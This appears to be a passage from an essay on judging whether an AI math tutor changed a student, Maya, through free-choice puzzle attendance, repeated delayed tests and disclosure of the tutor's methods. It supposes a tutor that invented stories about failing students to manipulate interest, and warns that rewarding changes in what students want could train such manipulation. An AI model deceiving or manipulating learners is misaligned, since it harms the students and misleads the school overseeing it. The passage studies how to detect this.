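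If Maya's school hopes that its students will come to enjoy mathematics, it could look at what they choose when the choice is free. Six months after they stop using the tutor, the school could offer an optional, ungraded evening of geometry puzzles that teachers won't mention to parents. If it had randomly assigned students to two versions of the tutor, a difference in attendance would be evidence that one version had changed them more. The school would need a lot of students, because even with 200 on each version, a difference between 20% and 28% attendance would narrowly miss the usual threshold for statistical significance.

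More students might also come because they had become better at puzzles, not because they cared more about maths. The school could check this by offering something that takes no skill, such as a talk on the history of geometry, or by asking students why they came.

A delayed test without the tutor would show which abilities lasted. It should include questions that are new to the tutor, and students should take it at least twice, perhaps after six weeks and again after six months, because a student who has kept what she learned can get the same score on a single delayed test as one who once knew much more and is still forgetting it.

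The school could then disclose the tutor's methods, including what its developer had rewarded, and ask students whether they still approved.

These measures are more useful together. Suppose Maya passes the delayed test, skips the puzzles and approves of how the tutor taught her. The tutor has then helped her get what she wanted, though not what her school hoped for. Now suppose she chooses the puzzles but withdraws her approval when she learns that the tutor invented stories about students who failed. Her new interest may be real, but the tutor deceived her to produce it, and someone looking only at attendance would count this as a success.

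Using free choices as a reward, even with good data, would train the tutor to change what students want by whatever methods worked, and the most effective method might not be honest teaching. It would be safer to keep free choices out of training and use them only to check a finished version. That protection would weaken if the developer tested fifty versions and released the one whose students changed the most, because selecting versions this way is itself a slow form of training.
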